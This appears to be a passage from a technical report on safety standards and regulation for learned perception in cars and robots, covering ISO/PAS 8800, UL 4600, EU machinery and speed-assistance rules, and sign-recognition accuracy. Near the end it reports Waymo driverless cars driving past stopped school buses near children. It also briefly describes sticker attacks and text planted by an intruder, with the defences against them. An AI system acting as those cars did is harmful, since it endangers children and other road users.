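The technology class depends on whether engineers can demonstrate the properties that safety requires. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction, and engineers can identify them. No such methods are known for Class III.

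A sign recogniser contains technology from more than one class. Its arithmetic libraries are ordinary code and belong to Class I. The trained network is more likely to be Class II or III, according to the technical report. For a Class II network at usage level A1, the developers assemble suitable requirements from existing standards and the report's later chapters. The table lists no approach for a Class III network at that level.

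Much therefore depends on whether the developers can justify Class II. The report gives no threshold of evidence for this, so two teams with similar detectors could reach different conclusions. The report presents its table only as an example classification, so a class assigned from it is not a certificate.

A recogniser that keeps learning on the road can fit the scheme only at level D, because levels A to C don't allow learning after development. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the uses at levels A1, A2 and C but doesn't apply the classification.

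The report is also more explicit about the difficulties of testing. Adding training images to reduce one risk can weaken the protection against another, and engineers can't test each protection separately. Performance can also decline over time. Data drift occurs when the inputs depart from those in the training set, for example because a city installs a new kind of illuminated sign. Concept drift occurs when the relationship between the inputs and the right output changes, as it could if a new law changed what drivers must do at an existing sign.

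### What the technical report adds on deliberate attacks

ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a section on malicious inputs, and its examples include physical stickers. It distinguishes inputs that break the software, such as by causing a buffer overflow, from inputs that make a model compute the wrong answer while the software works correctly. Existing IT security standards cover the first kind, but TR 5469 describes good practice from other software as insufficient for the second.

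It recommends evaluating how such attacks would affect safety before choosing countermeasures, since the risk depends on the camera and on the processing around the model. Developers may sometimes omit protection if the only people who could be harmed are also the only possible attackers. This exception doesn't apply to STOP signs, because anyone can put a sticker on one and strangers would suffer the consequences.

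The report also lists defences and their limits. Adversarial training adds attack examples to the training data, and other methods are designed to clean or randomise the input. Researchers have broken several of the cleaning methods, and combining different models doesn't always help. The report covers only how to keep the system safe when an attack occurs, not how to stop the attacker.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have been working on a successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still a draft in 2025. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements.

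### UL 4600 and its prompts

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020 and issued in a third edition in 2023. It addresses the safety case for a complete vehicle that operates without human supervision, including its maintenance, communications and interactions with people nearby. ISO/PAS 8800 covers only the AI elements.

Much of UL 4600 consists of prompts, which are topics the safety case has to address. They range from mandatory to recommended, and a developer may leave out some of the weaker ones with a justification. The standard doesn't prescribe a sensor, test method or failure rate. A prompt for the STOP sign detector might be "signs that are missing, damaged or vandalised" (an invented example). The developer could respond with test results, a map of the signs or a restriction on where the car drives, and would have to argue that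 the response is good enough.

Prompts help prevent omissions, but they don't improve a weak answer, so UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment of the safety case.

The standard also makes developers connect the safety case to measurements called safety performance indicators. Suppose the safety case contains the claim that the detector misses fewer than one STOP sign in 1,000. The manufacturer could compare detections with a map and set a limit on unexplained disagreements. If the fleet exceeds the limit, the claim is in doubt, and the manufacturer has to investigate even if no one has been hurt.

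### Safety cases in ISO/TS 5083 and United Nations rules

ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. It sits above ISO/PAS 8800 because its safety case covers the whole driving system, and the argument about the detector is one part of that case. According to ISO, Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. In 2023, Simkin gave the annex's planned title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI", so the committee then intended to treat safety and cybersecurity together.

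Both documents are voluntary, but a safety case can become a condition of approval. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping and entered into force in January 2021, requires manufacturers to explain their safety concept to the authority. The UN vehicle-rules forum has since drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems. The draft would require manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case, and to monitor their vehicles in service. Authorities would assess the safety case and check it with tests on tracks and public roads.

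The forum planned to vote on the draft in June 2026. If adopted then, it would normally enter into force around the beginning of 2027. These are planned dates, so manufacturers should confirm the final text and timing with the UN Economic Commission for Europe before relying on them.

An approval authority that assesses a safety case needs to understand machine learning well enough to question the manufacturer's sample of signs. The manufacturer usually knows far more about its detector than the authority does.

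### Can process evidence show that a model is safe?

The main objection to ISO/PAS 8800 is that a manufacturer can follow a careful process and still end up with a poor detector. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes it as process guidelines that assume engineers have already completed the safety analyses and written the system-level requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 also depends on someone having divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that this hasn't been done for level 3 systems.

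The same gap appears in Hawkins's example, where the permitted number of missed signs is blank. Without that number, nobody can tell whether 95% of frames is a strict or lax requirement.

According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, the committee considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for either the process or the product, because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

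This is a good reason not to set a universal failure rate, since an engine controller and a STOP sign detector have little in common, but it is a weaker reason to leave the form of the evidence open. A future edition could require every manufacturer of a sign recogniser to state the miss rate for each sign and the size of the test sample, without prescribing the rate. Approval authorities could then compare detectors more easily.

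ISO/PAS 8800 requires tests of the model, with pass/fail criteria, and validation in the complete system, so the objection is also somewhat unfair if it implies that paperwork alone is enough. But the manufacturer derives the criteria, so two detectors with very different miss rates could both conform. ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives the reason for relying on process. It describes two ways to verify a learned model, and extracting an explanation of the model's behaviour that people can understand is generally harder than judging the risk indirectly from how the developers built the system.

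Rapid change has already affected ISO/PAS 8800. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines language models in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what people want.

### The planned ISO 8800 series

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, fourteen months after publication. The committee first proposed splitting it into parts that would remain publicly available specifications. It abandoned the proposal for Part 2 of *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* on 16 March 2026, and the proposal for Part 1 has also lapsed.

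The work now continues as a series of full International Standards. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define vocabulary and concepts. *Part 2*, the proposal for general requirements mentioned earlier, will also define the AI safety life cycle.

ISO has registered Parts 1 and 2 as new projects, a stage before the first working draft, so carmakers will probably have to use the 2024 specification for several more years. The scope of the new series refers to "AI errors" in place of the current list of output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The committee has not yet decided whether errors that someone provokes with a sticker will count as AI errors.

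## Robots and driverless machines: certified sensors and the entry of learned perception

A factory robot can keep people safe without recognising them. When a sensor detects anything entering a guarded area, whether a worker, a trolley or a sheet of cardboard, the robot slows or stops. This causes some unnecessary stops, but the designer doesn't have to show that a neural network can tell people from other objects.

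Stopping for every object works less well once robots leave their work cells. A delivery robot that did this in a busy warehouse corridor would rarely reach its destination. Manufacturers are therefore adding learned perception to machines whose safety standards assume simpler sensors.

### Detecting presence

A light curtain is a row of infrared beams between two posts. If someone reaches between the posts, their arm blocks at least one beam and the machine stops. The machine also stops if an emitter burns out, because its beam goes dark. But when a learned detector misses someone, its output is the same as for an empty floor, so the machine keeps running.

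A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane, often at shin height, and times the echoes. An engineer draws a protective field in its software, and any echo from inside that field stops the machine. Many installations add a larger warning field, where an echo only slows the machine.

IEC 61496 is the standard for these protective sensors. IEC sells the text, so the details here come from secondary accounts, as do those of ISO 13849, ISO 13855 and IEC TS 62998 below. Scanners must detect test pieces of a specified width, including one that reflects only 1.8% of the light. In effect, the standard uses a cylinder of known size and reflectance in place of a person, so the scanner's designer has a complete specification of what to detect, which the designer of a STOP sign detector lacks.

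Presence sensors have performance insufficiencies too. A scanner at shin height can miss a raised forklift tine or a person leaning over its detection field from a platform. But engineers can identify most of these gaps from a drawing of the scan plane.

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, appeared in a new edition in 2025. Part 1 treats the robot as "an incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025), presumably because a bare arm has no tool, task or surroundings yet. Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell around it and, according to The Robot Report, includes safeguarding methods. The new edition also includes requirements for robots that share a space with people, which used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. One way to make such a robot safe is to limit its force so that contact does not injure anyone, which requires no recognition either.

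### Performance levels

The scanner is only the first part of the safety function. A controller has to process its signal, and contactors or brakes have to stop the motor. ISO 13849 grades the whole chain by performance level, from a to e.

The required level depends on whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. A strong robot arm can cause serious injury, and someone who works beside it all day is exposed often. If that person could get out of the way, the required level is d, and otherwise it is e.

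| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years of continuous operation |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The total failure rate is the sum of the parts' rates. If the scanner contributes 8 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the brakes 5 × 10⁻⁸, the total is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is within level d. A low rate alone isn't enough, because the standard also sets conditions on the structure of the circuit and on how many faults the circuit detects by itself.

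The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d with two channels, so that one fault could not disable the protection. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes for functional safety and, as ANSI notes, specifies a test of the maximum force for Class I. In Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a robot maker says the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011, and expects every manufacturer to have gaps to fill.

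As in ISO 26262, these rates cover hardware failures but not cases where a working sensor fails to detect a person. This omission matters little for a scanner, because the test pieces cover detection separately, but such missed detections are the main risk with a learned detector.

### The separation distance

A sensor protects someone only if the machine stops before the person reaches it. ISO 13855, on the positioning of safeguards, gives the minimum distance as

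S = K × T + C

Here K is the person's approach speed (1.6 m/s for someone walking), T is the total time from detection to standstill, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach into the area before the sensor responds.

Suppose a scanner monitors the area around a robot arm with a horizontal field 0.3 m above the floor. The scanner responds in 0.08 s, and the arm stops in another 0.5 s. C allows for a person reaching an arm out over the field. For a low horizontal field, it is 1.2 m minus 0.4 times the field's height, which here is 1.08 m.

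S = 1.6 × 0.58 + 1.08 = 2.0 m

A camera and a learned detector that processes 10 frames a second could replace the scanner. If the detector can miss a person in three successive frames, T grows by 0.3 s and the distance by 0.48 m, to about 2.5 m. The effect is larger for a mobile robot because the robot and the person are both moving. If the robot approaches at 1.5 m/s, the gap closes at 3.1 m/s, and the same three missed frames add 0.93 m to the distance.

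The allowance of three missed frames is arbitrary, and a designer would have to justify it. If the detector misses each frame with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, it will miss four in a row, one more than the design allows for, in one of every 160,000 approaches. Allowing for five missed frames lowers the chance of exceeding the allowance to one in 64 million, but adds 0.8 m instead of 0.48 m.

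However, successive frames are far from independent. A worker in dark overalls who crouches behind a cart looks much the same in every frame, so the detector may miss the worker in all of them until the robot arrives. The formula can allow for a delay in detection, but no added distance would protect a worker whom the detector keeps missing, so the robot needs another sensor for such cases.

### Sensors whose performance is statistical

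Outdoors, rain, fog or dust may cause a laser scanner to stop the machine, and radar and 3D cameras don't fit the standard tests for light curtains and scanners. IEC TS 62998 gives manufacturers a way to qualify such sensors. It applies where no product standard covers the sensor, or where the sensor does more than its standard covers.

The manufacturer states what the sensor can detect, with what probability and under which conditions, and assigns it a performance class that corresponds to a performance level. The specification also covers combinations of sensors. A sensor may output confidence information with its measurements, so a robot could slow down when fog makes them less certain.

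This is closer to what a learned detector needs. But a manufacturer would have to check a network's score against real misses before passing it on as confidence information. The stated probability of detection must also come from a fair sample of people, clothing and postures, and IEC TS 62998 doesn't make that sample easier to collect.

Safety-rated cameras already exist. Pilz's SafetyEYE monitored a work area from above with three cameras, and Pilz described it as suitable for functions up to performance level d. SICK rates its safeVisionary2, a camera that measures distance by timing reflected light, at level c. Both devices check whether something occupies a defined space, so they work more like a three-dimensional light curtain than a detector that recognises people.

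A performance level assigned to a learned system, like an ASIL assigned to a chip, may not cover the network's failures to detect objects, so a buyer should ask what the rating covers.

Safety also depends on whether the network can cancel a stop. In a cautious design, the scanner keeps control of the emergency stop, and the network can only make the robot slow down earlier or choose a wider path. If the network misses a person, the encounter is less comfortable, but the scanner still stops the robot. In a riskier design, the scanner detects an object and the network cancels the stop because it classifies the object as a pallet. This avoids unnecessary stops but endangers anyone the network mistakes for a pallet. The network is then part of the safety function, which is usage level A1 in ISO/IEC TR 5469.

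### What European law requires from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers robots and driverless trucks but not cars, and it makes the order of the three-step method legally binding.

The regulation adds two categories to its list of high-risk products: safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. Both are in Part A of the list, and according to the European Parliament's summary, a third party must always assess the conformity of Part A products. Ordinary devices for detecting people, such as laser scanners, are in Part B. According to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG, Part B products need outside assessment only if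 the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission recognises for this purpose.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Most learned detectors are frozen, so their weights stay the same after sale. Intertek (2025) argues that frozen detectors still count as self-evolving, because the evolution took place in training and shows in operation. Intertek sells certification, so it has an interest in a broad reading. Gowling WLG similarly concludes that any machine learning in a safety function will require certification by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out such assessments.

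Parts of the text support a narrower reading. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour and restricts changes during its "learning phase". Neither phrase fits a frozen network well. For person detectors, the dispute may matter less than it seems, because a frozen detector would still fall under Part B as a device for detecting people. Its manufacturer probably could not apply existing harmonised standards in full, so Part B would also require third-party assessment.

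A frozen sign reader doesn't detect people, so on the narrow interpretation it might appear in neither part of the list, even if a robot slowed down only because of it. Its manufacturer could then do the assessment itself, unless authorities treated the sign reader as one of the "logic units" in Part B.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. The machines must also record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. If a robot hits someone, an authority could ask for the record and find out whether the detector had registered the person.

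### Protection against corruption

Section 1.1.9 of Annex III covers "corruption", meaning accidental or deliberate changes. Manufacturers must identify the software and data on which a machine's compliance depends and protect them adequately. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software. The weights of a safety-related network are presumably data of this kind, so the machine should keep evidence if someone replaces them.

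Section 1.1.9 seems not to cover a sticker on a warning sign, because the sticker changes nothing inside the robot. In the broader section 1.2.1, the European Union requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, external influences that include "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". If a robot depends on a sign for its safety, altering the sign could plausibly count as such an attempt. Courts and guidance need not accept that reading, and a manufacturer could reply that the attack was not foreseeable in a locked factory.

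The *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), published in January by the machine tool makers' association CECIMO, asked for a postponement of section 1.1.9 and of the rule on keeping logs of software changes. It argued that the requirements were unclear and that the relevant standards would not arrive until late 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay. It feared that companies that had not yet prepared would not use the extra time, and that buyers would later struggle to tell protected machines from unprotected ones.

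Manufacturers have to guess what "adequately protected" means until there is a standard, but the regulation has been public since 2023, and they can identify critical software without a standard. The July 2026 amendment did not change the starting date.

### The 2026 amendment

That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. Before it, a camera that stops a machine when it detects a person could have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The amendment removes machinery from the part of the AI Act whose detailed requirements for high-risk AI apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may rely on those written for the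 AI Act.

EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The general safety requirements for machines continue to apply in the meantime.

The Social Europe opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* is more critical. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. In this example, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model failed. The article argues that machinery will now have no specific AI rules, on matters such as data governance, until 2028.

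Machinery would face most of this gap even if it had stayed in the AI Act, because the same amendment postpones the Act's high-risk duties for AI in all other regulated products to 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. If the Commission finishes on time and neither Parliament nor the Council objects, machine makers will be no further behind than makers of lifts or toys.

The change to the definition of a safety component may matter more for signs. The European Union now ties a safety function to the provider's intended purpose, and excludes systems intended only for user assistance, convenience or automation. A supplier could sell a sign reader as a navigation aid and stay outside the high-risk rules. An integrator could then use it to slow robots near a dangerous area, which is a purpose the supplier never assessed.

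### Robots that fall when they stop

Each robot standard covers certain machines in certain places, and none of the published standards fits walking robots well. The table draws on the published scopes and, for the first three rows, on BSI's notice of a proposed new standard.

| Document | Machines | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their cells | Does not address the risks of moving around |
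| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes self-balancing robots |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, such as personal care robots | Does not address industrial settings |
| ISO working draft on industrial mobile robots | Other mobile robots in workplaces closed to the public | Excludes driverless trucks and self-balancing robots |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Excludes robots that a person steers entirely |

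ISO 3691-4 shows how much a standard can achieve with presence detection. By common accounts, a truck has to stop for a test cylinder about the size of a body lying across its path, and for an upright one about as thick as a leg. The truck's function for detecting people must reach performance level d.

A humanoid can't rely on the same stop, because the protective measures described so far assume that a machine is safe once it stands still without power. ISO defines "actively controlled stability" as needing active control to remain balanced, and notes that such a robot could become unstable without power. An emergency stop that cuts the motors could drop the robot on the person the stop was meant to protect.

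A robot that might topple needs a larger separation distance. Suppose a humanoid 1.7 m tall walks at 1 m/s and needs one second to stop and stand steadily. In that time, a person approaching it covers 1.6 m and the robot about 0.5 m. If the robot might topple at the end, its height adds another 1.7 m, for a total of 3.8 m before any allowance for missed frames. This calculation is an illustration, not a formula from the draft. That distance would rule out most shared work, so manufacturers have a strong reason to show that their robots can safely sit or kneel rather than fall.

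ISO 25785-1, the standard that should settle these questions, is still a draft. It was a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 it was a committee draft on which national bodies were commenting. At least one further draft and ballot would normally follow, so publication before 2027 is unlikely. DIN lists a project, begun in March 2026, to adopt it as a European standard as well. Robots of this kind are already in use, as ISO acknowledged in its proposal for the standard.

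### When a robot meets a warning sign

ISO 7010 includes a prohibition sign, P006, that bars forklifts and other industrial vehicles. The sign is meant for drivers. A driverless truck has nobody aboard to read it, and a laser scanner mounted near the floor will not detect it on the wall.

The published scopes of the robot standards mention no requirement for robots to read safety signs. The full texts, which must be bought, could contain one, but a general requirement is unlikely because the standards assign safety tasks to people. According to ISO (2025), Part 2 of ISO 10218 covers the integration, operation and maintenance of the robot application and the information that goes with it. The American series for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, gained a third part in 2026. ANSI says it sets out the responsibilities of the user, meaning the company that runs the robots, at the specific place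 of operation.

In practice, someone on site has to turn the sign into a programmed zone. Suppose a safety manager puts up P006 to keep trucks out of a corridor. The integrator or a trained employee then marks the corridor as closed on the fleet's map and tests that a truck stays out. The boundary is now marked both on the wall for people and in the software for machines. ISO 3691-4 relies on a similar arrangement for driverless trucks, in which the site operator prepares and marks zones according to the clearance around the truck.

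Relying on the map is reliable while it matches the sign, and tampering with the sign does not affect the robot. But if the manager moves the sign and nobody updates the map, the robot will keep following the old boundary. For permanent signs, an ordinary procedure can prevent this, such as requiring a map change before anyone may put up a new sign.

Temporary signs are harder for robots to handle. Suppose a cleaner mops a floor and puts out a folding stand with W011, the warning for a slippery surface. A worker sees it and walks more slowly. A robot with a scanner detects an obstacle about the width of a leg, steers around it and continues at full speed across the wet floor. A humanoid may fall, and a wheeled robot will take longer to stop, although its separation distance was calculated on the assumption that its stopping distance is fixed. Updating the fleet's map would help, but a cleaner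 is unlikely to have access to it, and the floor may be dry before anyone else makes the change.

Learned sign recognition would be most useful here, and it can be fairly safe if it only adds caution. If a robot slows down at every W011 sign it recognises, missing one leaves it no worse off than a robot that cannot read signs, and a false detection delays it by a few seconds. General models that can interpret a whole scene might also detect the mop, but a model that follows printed text could follow text printed by an intruder.

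The danger is that the site comes to depend on the robots' ability to read signs, as with the forklift sign at the doorway in the earlier example. After watching robots slow down at signs for a few months, employees may stop marking zones in the map. The site's risk assessment should therefore state whether this ability counts as protection. If it does, the assessment should also give the miss rate for each sign, measured at the height, distance and lighting the robots will encounter.

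For humanoids, these duties would fit best in Part 2 of ISO 25785, which will cover integrating the robots into applications. ISO plans to develop that part separately.

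## How reliably machines read intact signs, and what regulators require

The European Union requires carmakers to measure how well their vehicles read speed limit signs. Its rules on intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers about speeding or limits the car's speed, have applied since July 2022, and a vehicle whose system fails the tests cannot get type approval. The tests cover only speed limits, so a vehicle could pass without detecting any of the STOP signs on the test route.

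These figures come from the original 2021 text. Anyone applying the thresholds should check them against the European Commission's consolidated version of September 2023.

### The catalogue and the tests

The catalogue of national signs lists the speed that the system should report for each sign and each category of vehicle. The system must do more than read digits. For example, the sign at the edge of a Belgian town shows the town's name and no number, but a car that passes it should report 50 km/h. When the car leaves the town, it should report 90, or 70 if the system can tell that it is in a region with the lower limit. The catalogue also requires electronic signs to refresh at least 1,000 times a second.

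The first test checks whether the car can read a sign it has no other way of knowing about. A technical service, a testing organisation that works with the approval authority, picks at least three signs that show a number, including electronic ones. The car's map must not contain their positions, and on a public road they must also differ from the signs that normally stand there. The car passes if it displays the right limit no later than two seconds after passing each sign. A similar test covers at least three signs that imply a limit without stating it. The manufacturer supplies documents for the rest of the catalogue.

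The European Commission requires the test signs to be genuine and to match national standards for design, size and position, with no significant fading, bending or vandalism and nothing covering them. The car must have a clear view of the sign for at least one second, without blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. A manufacturer can ask for harder conditions but doesn't have to accept them. The test therefore excludes the faded sign at dusk from the earlier example, as well as signs with stickers on them.

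Three signs is also a very small sample. A system that reads only half of all speed-limit signs would pass a three-sign test one time in eight.

The two-second allowance suits a speed limit, because a limit applies for some distance. At 80 km/h a car travels 44 metres in two seconds. If it recognised a STOP sign that late, it would already have crossed the junction.

A second, longer test takes place in ordinary traffic. The car drives 400 km, with at least a quarter of the distance on each of three types of road (urban, non-urban and motorway or similar) and at least 15% in darkness. The technical service may end the drive after 300 km if the result has settled. The score is the share of the distance over which the car had the right limit:

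TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%

To pass, a car needs at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road.

The manufacturer agrees on the test route in advance with the technical service and the authority. The manufacturer may also drive the car beforehand to calibrate the sensors, but not on that route. This driving is normally limited to 100 km, but can be longer if the system relies on machine learning. The longer distance seems meant for systems that keep learning in the car, because a detector that no longer learns would gain little from it.

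### What 90% of the distance allows

A score based on distance gives long stretches of road more weight than short ones, and some of the most important limits apply to short stretches. If the route includes 100 km of urban roads, the car is allowed to have the wrong limit for 20 km of them. It could miss 66 zones of 300 metres each, all of them outside schools, and still score 95% overall if it got everything else right. But it would fail if it missed a single sign that set the limit for 21 km of a 100 km motorway section.

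The score also combines sign recognition with map data. If the camera misses a sign but the map supplies the correct limit, the distance counts as correct. This is reasonable in a test of driver assistance, since the driver only needs the right limit. The European Commission regards a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the most reliable design. But a TP_D of 95% could come from an excellent camera with a poor map or a poor camera with an excellent map, and the two cars would behave very differently at roadworks.

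The technical service excludes stretches where signs are partly hidden, badly angled, missing or ambiguous, or where a sign's meaning changed in the past year. The manufacturer can ask to count any excluded stretches where the car got the limit right. Suppose 40 km of a 400 km route is excluded and the car is correct on 322 of the remaining 360 km. It scores 89.4% and fails. If it also had the right limit on 30 km of the excluded distance, and the technical service agrees to count them, the score becomes 352 out of 390, or 90.3%. The rule rewards systems that can handle hidden signs, but it also means that the difficult cases can only raise the score.

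The technical service can also agree to ignore a false detection if the sign that caused it looked "very realistic or life-like". A photograph of a speed limit sign on a billboard might qualify, though a safety engineer would want to count that false detection.

The European Commission deliberately kept these demands modest. The regulation's recitals, which are its non-binding introduction, describe a "best-effort" system that need not interpret signs better than an average driver. The driver stays responsible for obeying the limit, and can switch the system off until the car next starts or override a speed limiter by pressing harder on the accelerator. Vehicles must also show a warning light if something blocks the camera for more than a moment.

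A misreading can matter even with a driver present. The regulation lets a car with the speed-control version brake at up to 3 m/s². If such a car read 30 km/h on a motorway where the limit is 130 km/h, it could slow by 100 km/h in a little over nine seconds unless the driver intervened. A sensible manufacturer would filter out such an implausible reading, although a numerical sign is supposed to take precedence over the map.

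The speed-assistance system may switch off while an automated driving system controls the speed. The pass marks therefore apply when a person is watching the road, and automated systems have separate approval rules.

The recital on sign placement encourages member states to put signs where streets merge or cross in ways that drivers find hard to recognise, because the cars will have difficulty recognising them too. A carmaker does not control where signs stand, but it must keep the system above the pass mark for 14 years after building the car. It must also offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years.

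### What the road data leave out

Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that gives new cars star ratings, also scores speed assistance. The ratings influence buyers, but a car can be sold without one.

The data that manufacturers must report under the regulation reveal little about accuracy. For two years from July 2024, approval authorities were to send the European Commission figures on how much people drive with the system switched on and how often they override the limit it displays. A driver might override it because the limit is wrong or because he is in a hurry. The regulation doesn't require manufacturers to report the share of signs that their cars read correctly, though they could estimate it from their test fleets.

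Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues propose a stricter kind of test in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*. They come from the car supplier ZF, a German testing company and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They wrote 50 requirements for learned components in vehicles and tried three of them on a traffic-sign recogniser. One requirement is that error stay within an allowed limit even in the worst case, such as bad weather, poor light or an attack. Another is that training and test data be independent of each other. They highly recommend both at every ASIL, including the lowest.

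The European road test partly meets the second requirement by keeping the calibration drive off the test route, but it doesn't address the first. Alagarswamy and colleagues describe the display of signs as pure assistance that never changes the car's speed. The speed-control version does change it, so by their description it would deserve at least as strict an audit as the display.

### Accuracy per image and per sign

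Researchers usually report accuracy per image, such as ResNet50's 92.6% on cropped road signs. A car's camera captures each sign in many successive images, so accuracy per sign can be much higher than accuracy per image, though it may be no higher.

Suppose a car takes ten usable pictures of a sign and accepts the majority reading. If each picture has a 7.4% chance of being misread, independently of the others, more than half will be wrong for about one sign in 38,000. But if the same problem causes all ten pictures to be misread together, as a bent sign or an unfamiliar design might, the car misreads about one sign in 14. The same benchmark score is compatible with both results. Real systems presumably fall in between, and only a count of signs passed on real roads can show where.

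Besides finding a sign and determining whether it applies, a car must store the speed limit until the next sign and discard it after a turn. The car could therefore regularly have the wrong limit even if its network had a perfect benchmark score.

The European road test measures that final result, which is its great advantage over a benchmark, but it does so in kilometres. A useful report would state how many signs of each type the car passed and how many it acted on correctly, and would separate out the cases where the map supplied the answer.

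### One missed sign every hundred hours

A recognition rate of 99.9% per sign sounds excellent. Suppose a car passes ten signs an hour that matter for safety:

missed signs per hour = 10 × (1 − 0.999) = 0.01

It misses one sign every 100 hours, a rate a million times the ASIL D hardware target of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

This comparison is striking but not like for like. The target covers only random hardware failures, and most missed signs cause no crash.

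If one missed sign in 1,000 led to a crash (an illustrative guess), the car would have such a crash once every 100,000 hours. Someone who drives 400 hours a year would have one about every 250 years. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each drove ten hours a day would miss 300 signs daily and have one about every three days. A recognition rate that looks harmless in a private car may therefore be unacceptable for a fleet operator, even though the risk per hour is the same.

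The European tests can't establish 99.9% accuracy. Even if a car read 300 signs on the route without an error, that would show with 95% confidence only that it reads at least about 99% of signs correctly.

### The school buses

American school buses carry their own STOP sign. While children get on or off, the bus flashes red lights and swings the sign out on an arm, and other drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped. In a letter to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, the US regulator NHTSA counted these signs and lights as traffic control devices, like signs on a pole (*Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025)).

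The letter followed an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car with no one at the wheel came out of a side street and stopped for a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the other side past the arm. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and investigators thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

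More incidents followed. In an email to Waymo, Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, cited 19 that the Austin school district had documented. By January 2026 the district's count had reached about two dozen, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo linked 12 citations to the problem, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025, and reported no collisions.

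Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The company had designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus and made it drive on to clear the way.

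On this account, the car detected enough to start stopping but then made the wrong decision, so a better sign recogniser would not have helped. The remedy was to give staying put for a bus with its lights flashing or its arm out priority over getting out of its way. In the terms of ISO 21448, this looks more like an insufficiency of specification than a perception problem, since two sensible rules conflicted and the car followed the wrong one.

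The feature had existed before August without causing this behaviour. The car's response to a STOP sign changed when engineers changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users will do. A manufacturer that repeats its sign tests only after retraining the sign detector would miss a problem like this.

The recall report, which Waymo had to file, gives the company's own explanation. NHTSA asked Waymo how its system detects and classifies stopped buses and, separately, what criteria allow the car or a remote assistant to proceed.

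A later incident suggests that it was right to ask. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove on past the extended stop arms.

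Here the car presumably requested help because its software could not reliably identify what was in view, so recognition played some part. The human who was asked then answered incorrectly, in clear weather and daylight. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Did the fix work, and compared with whom?

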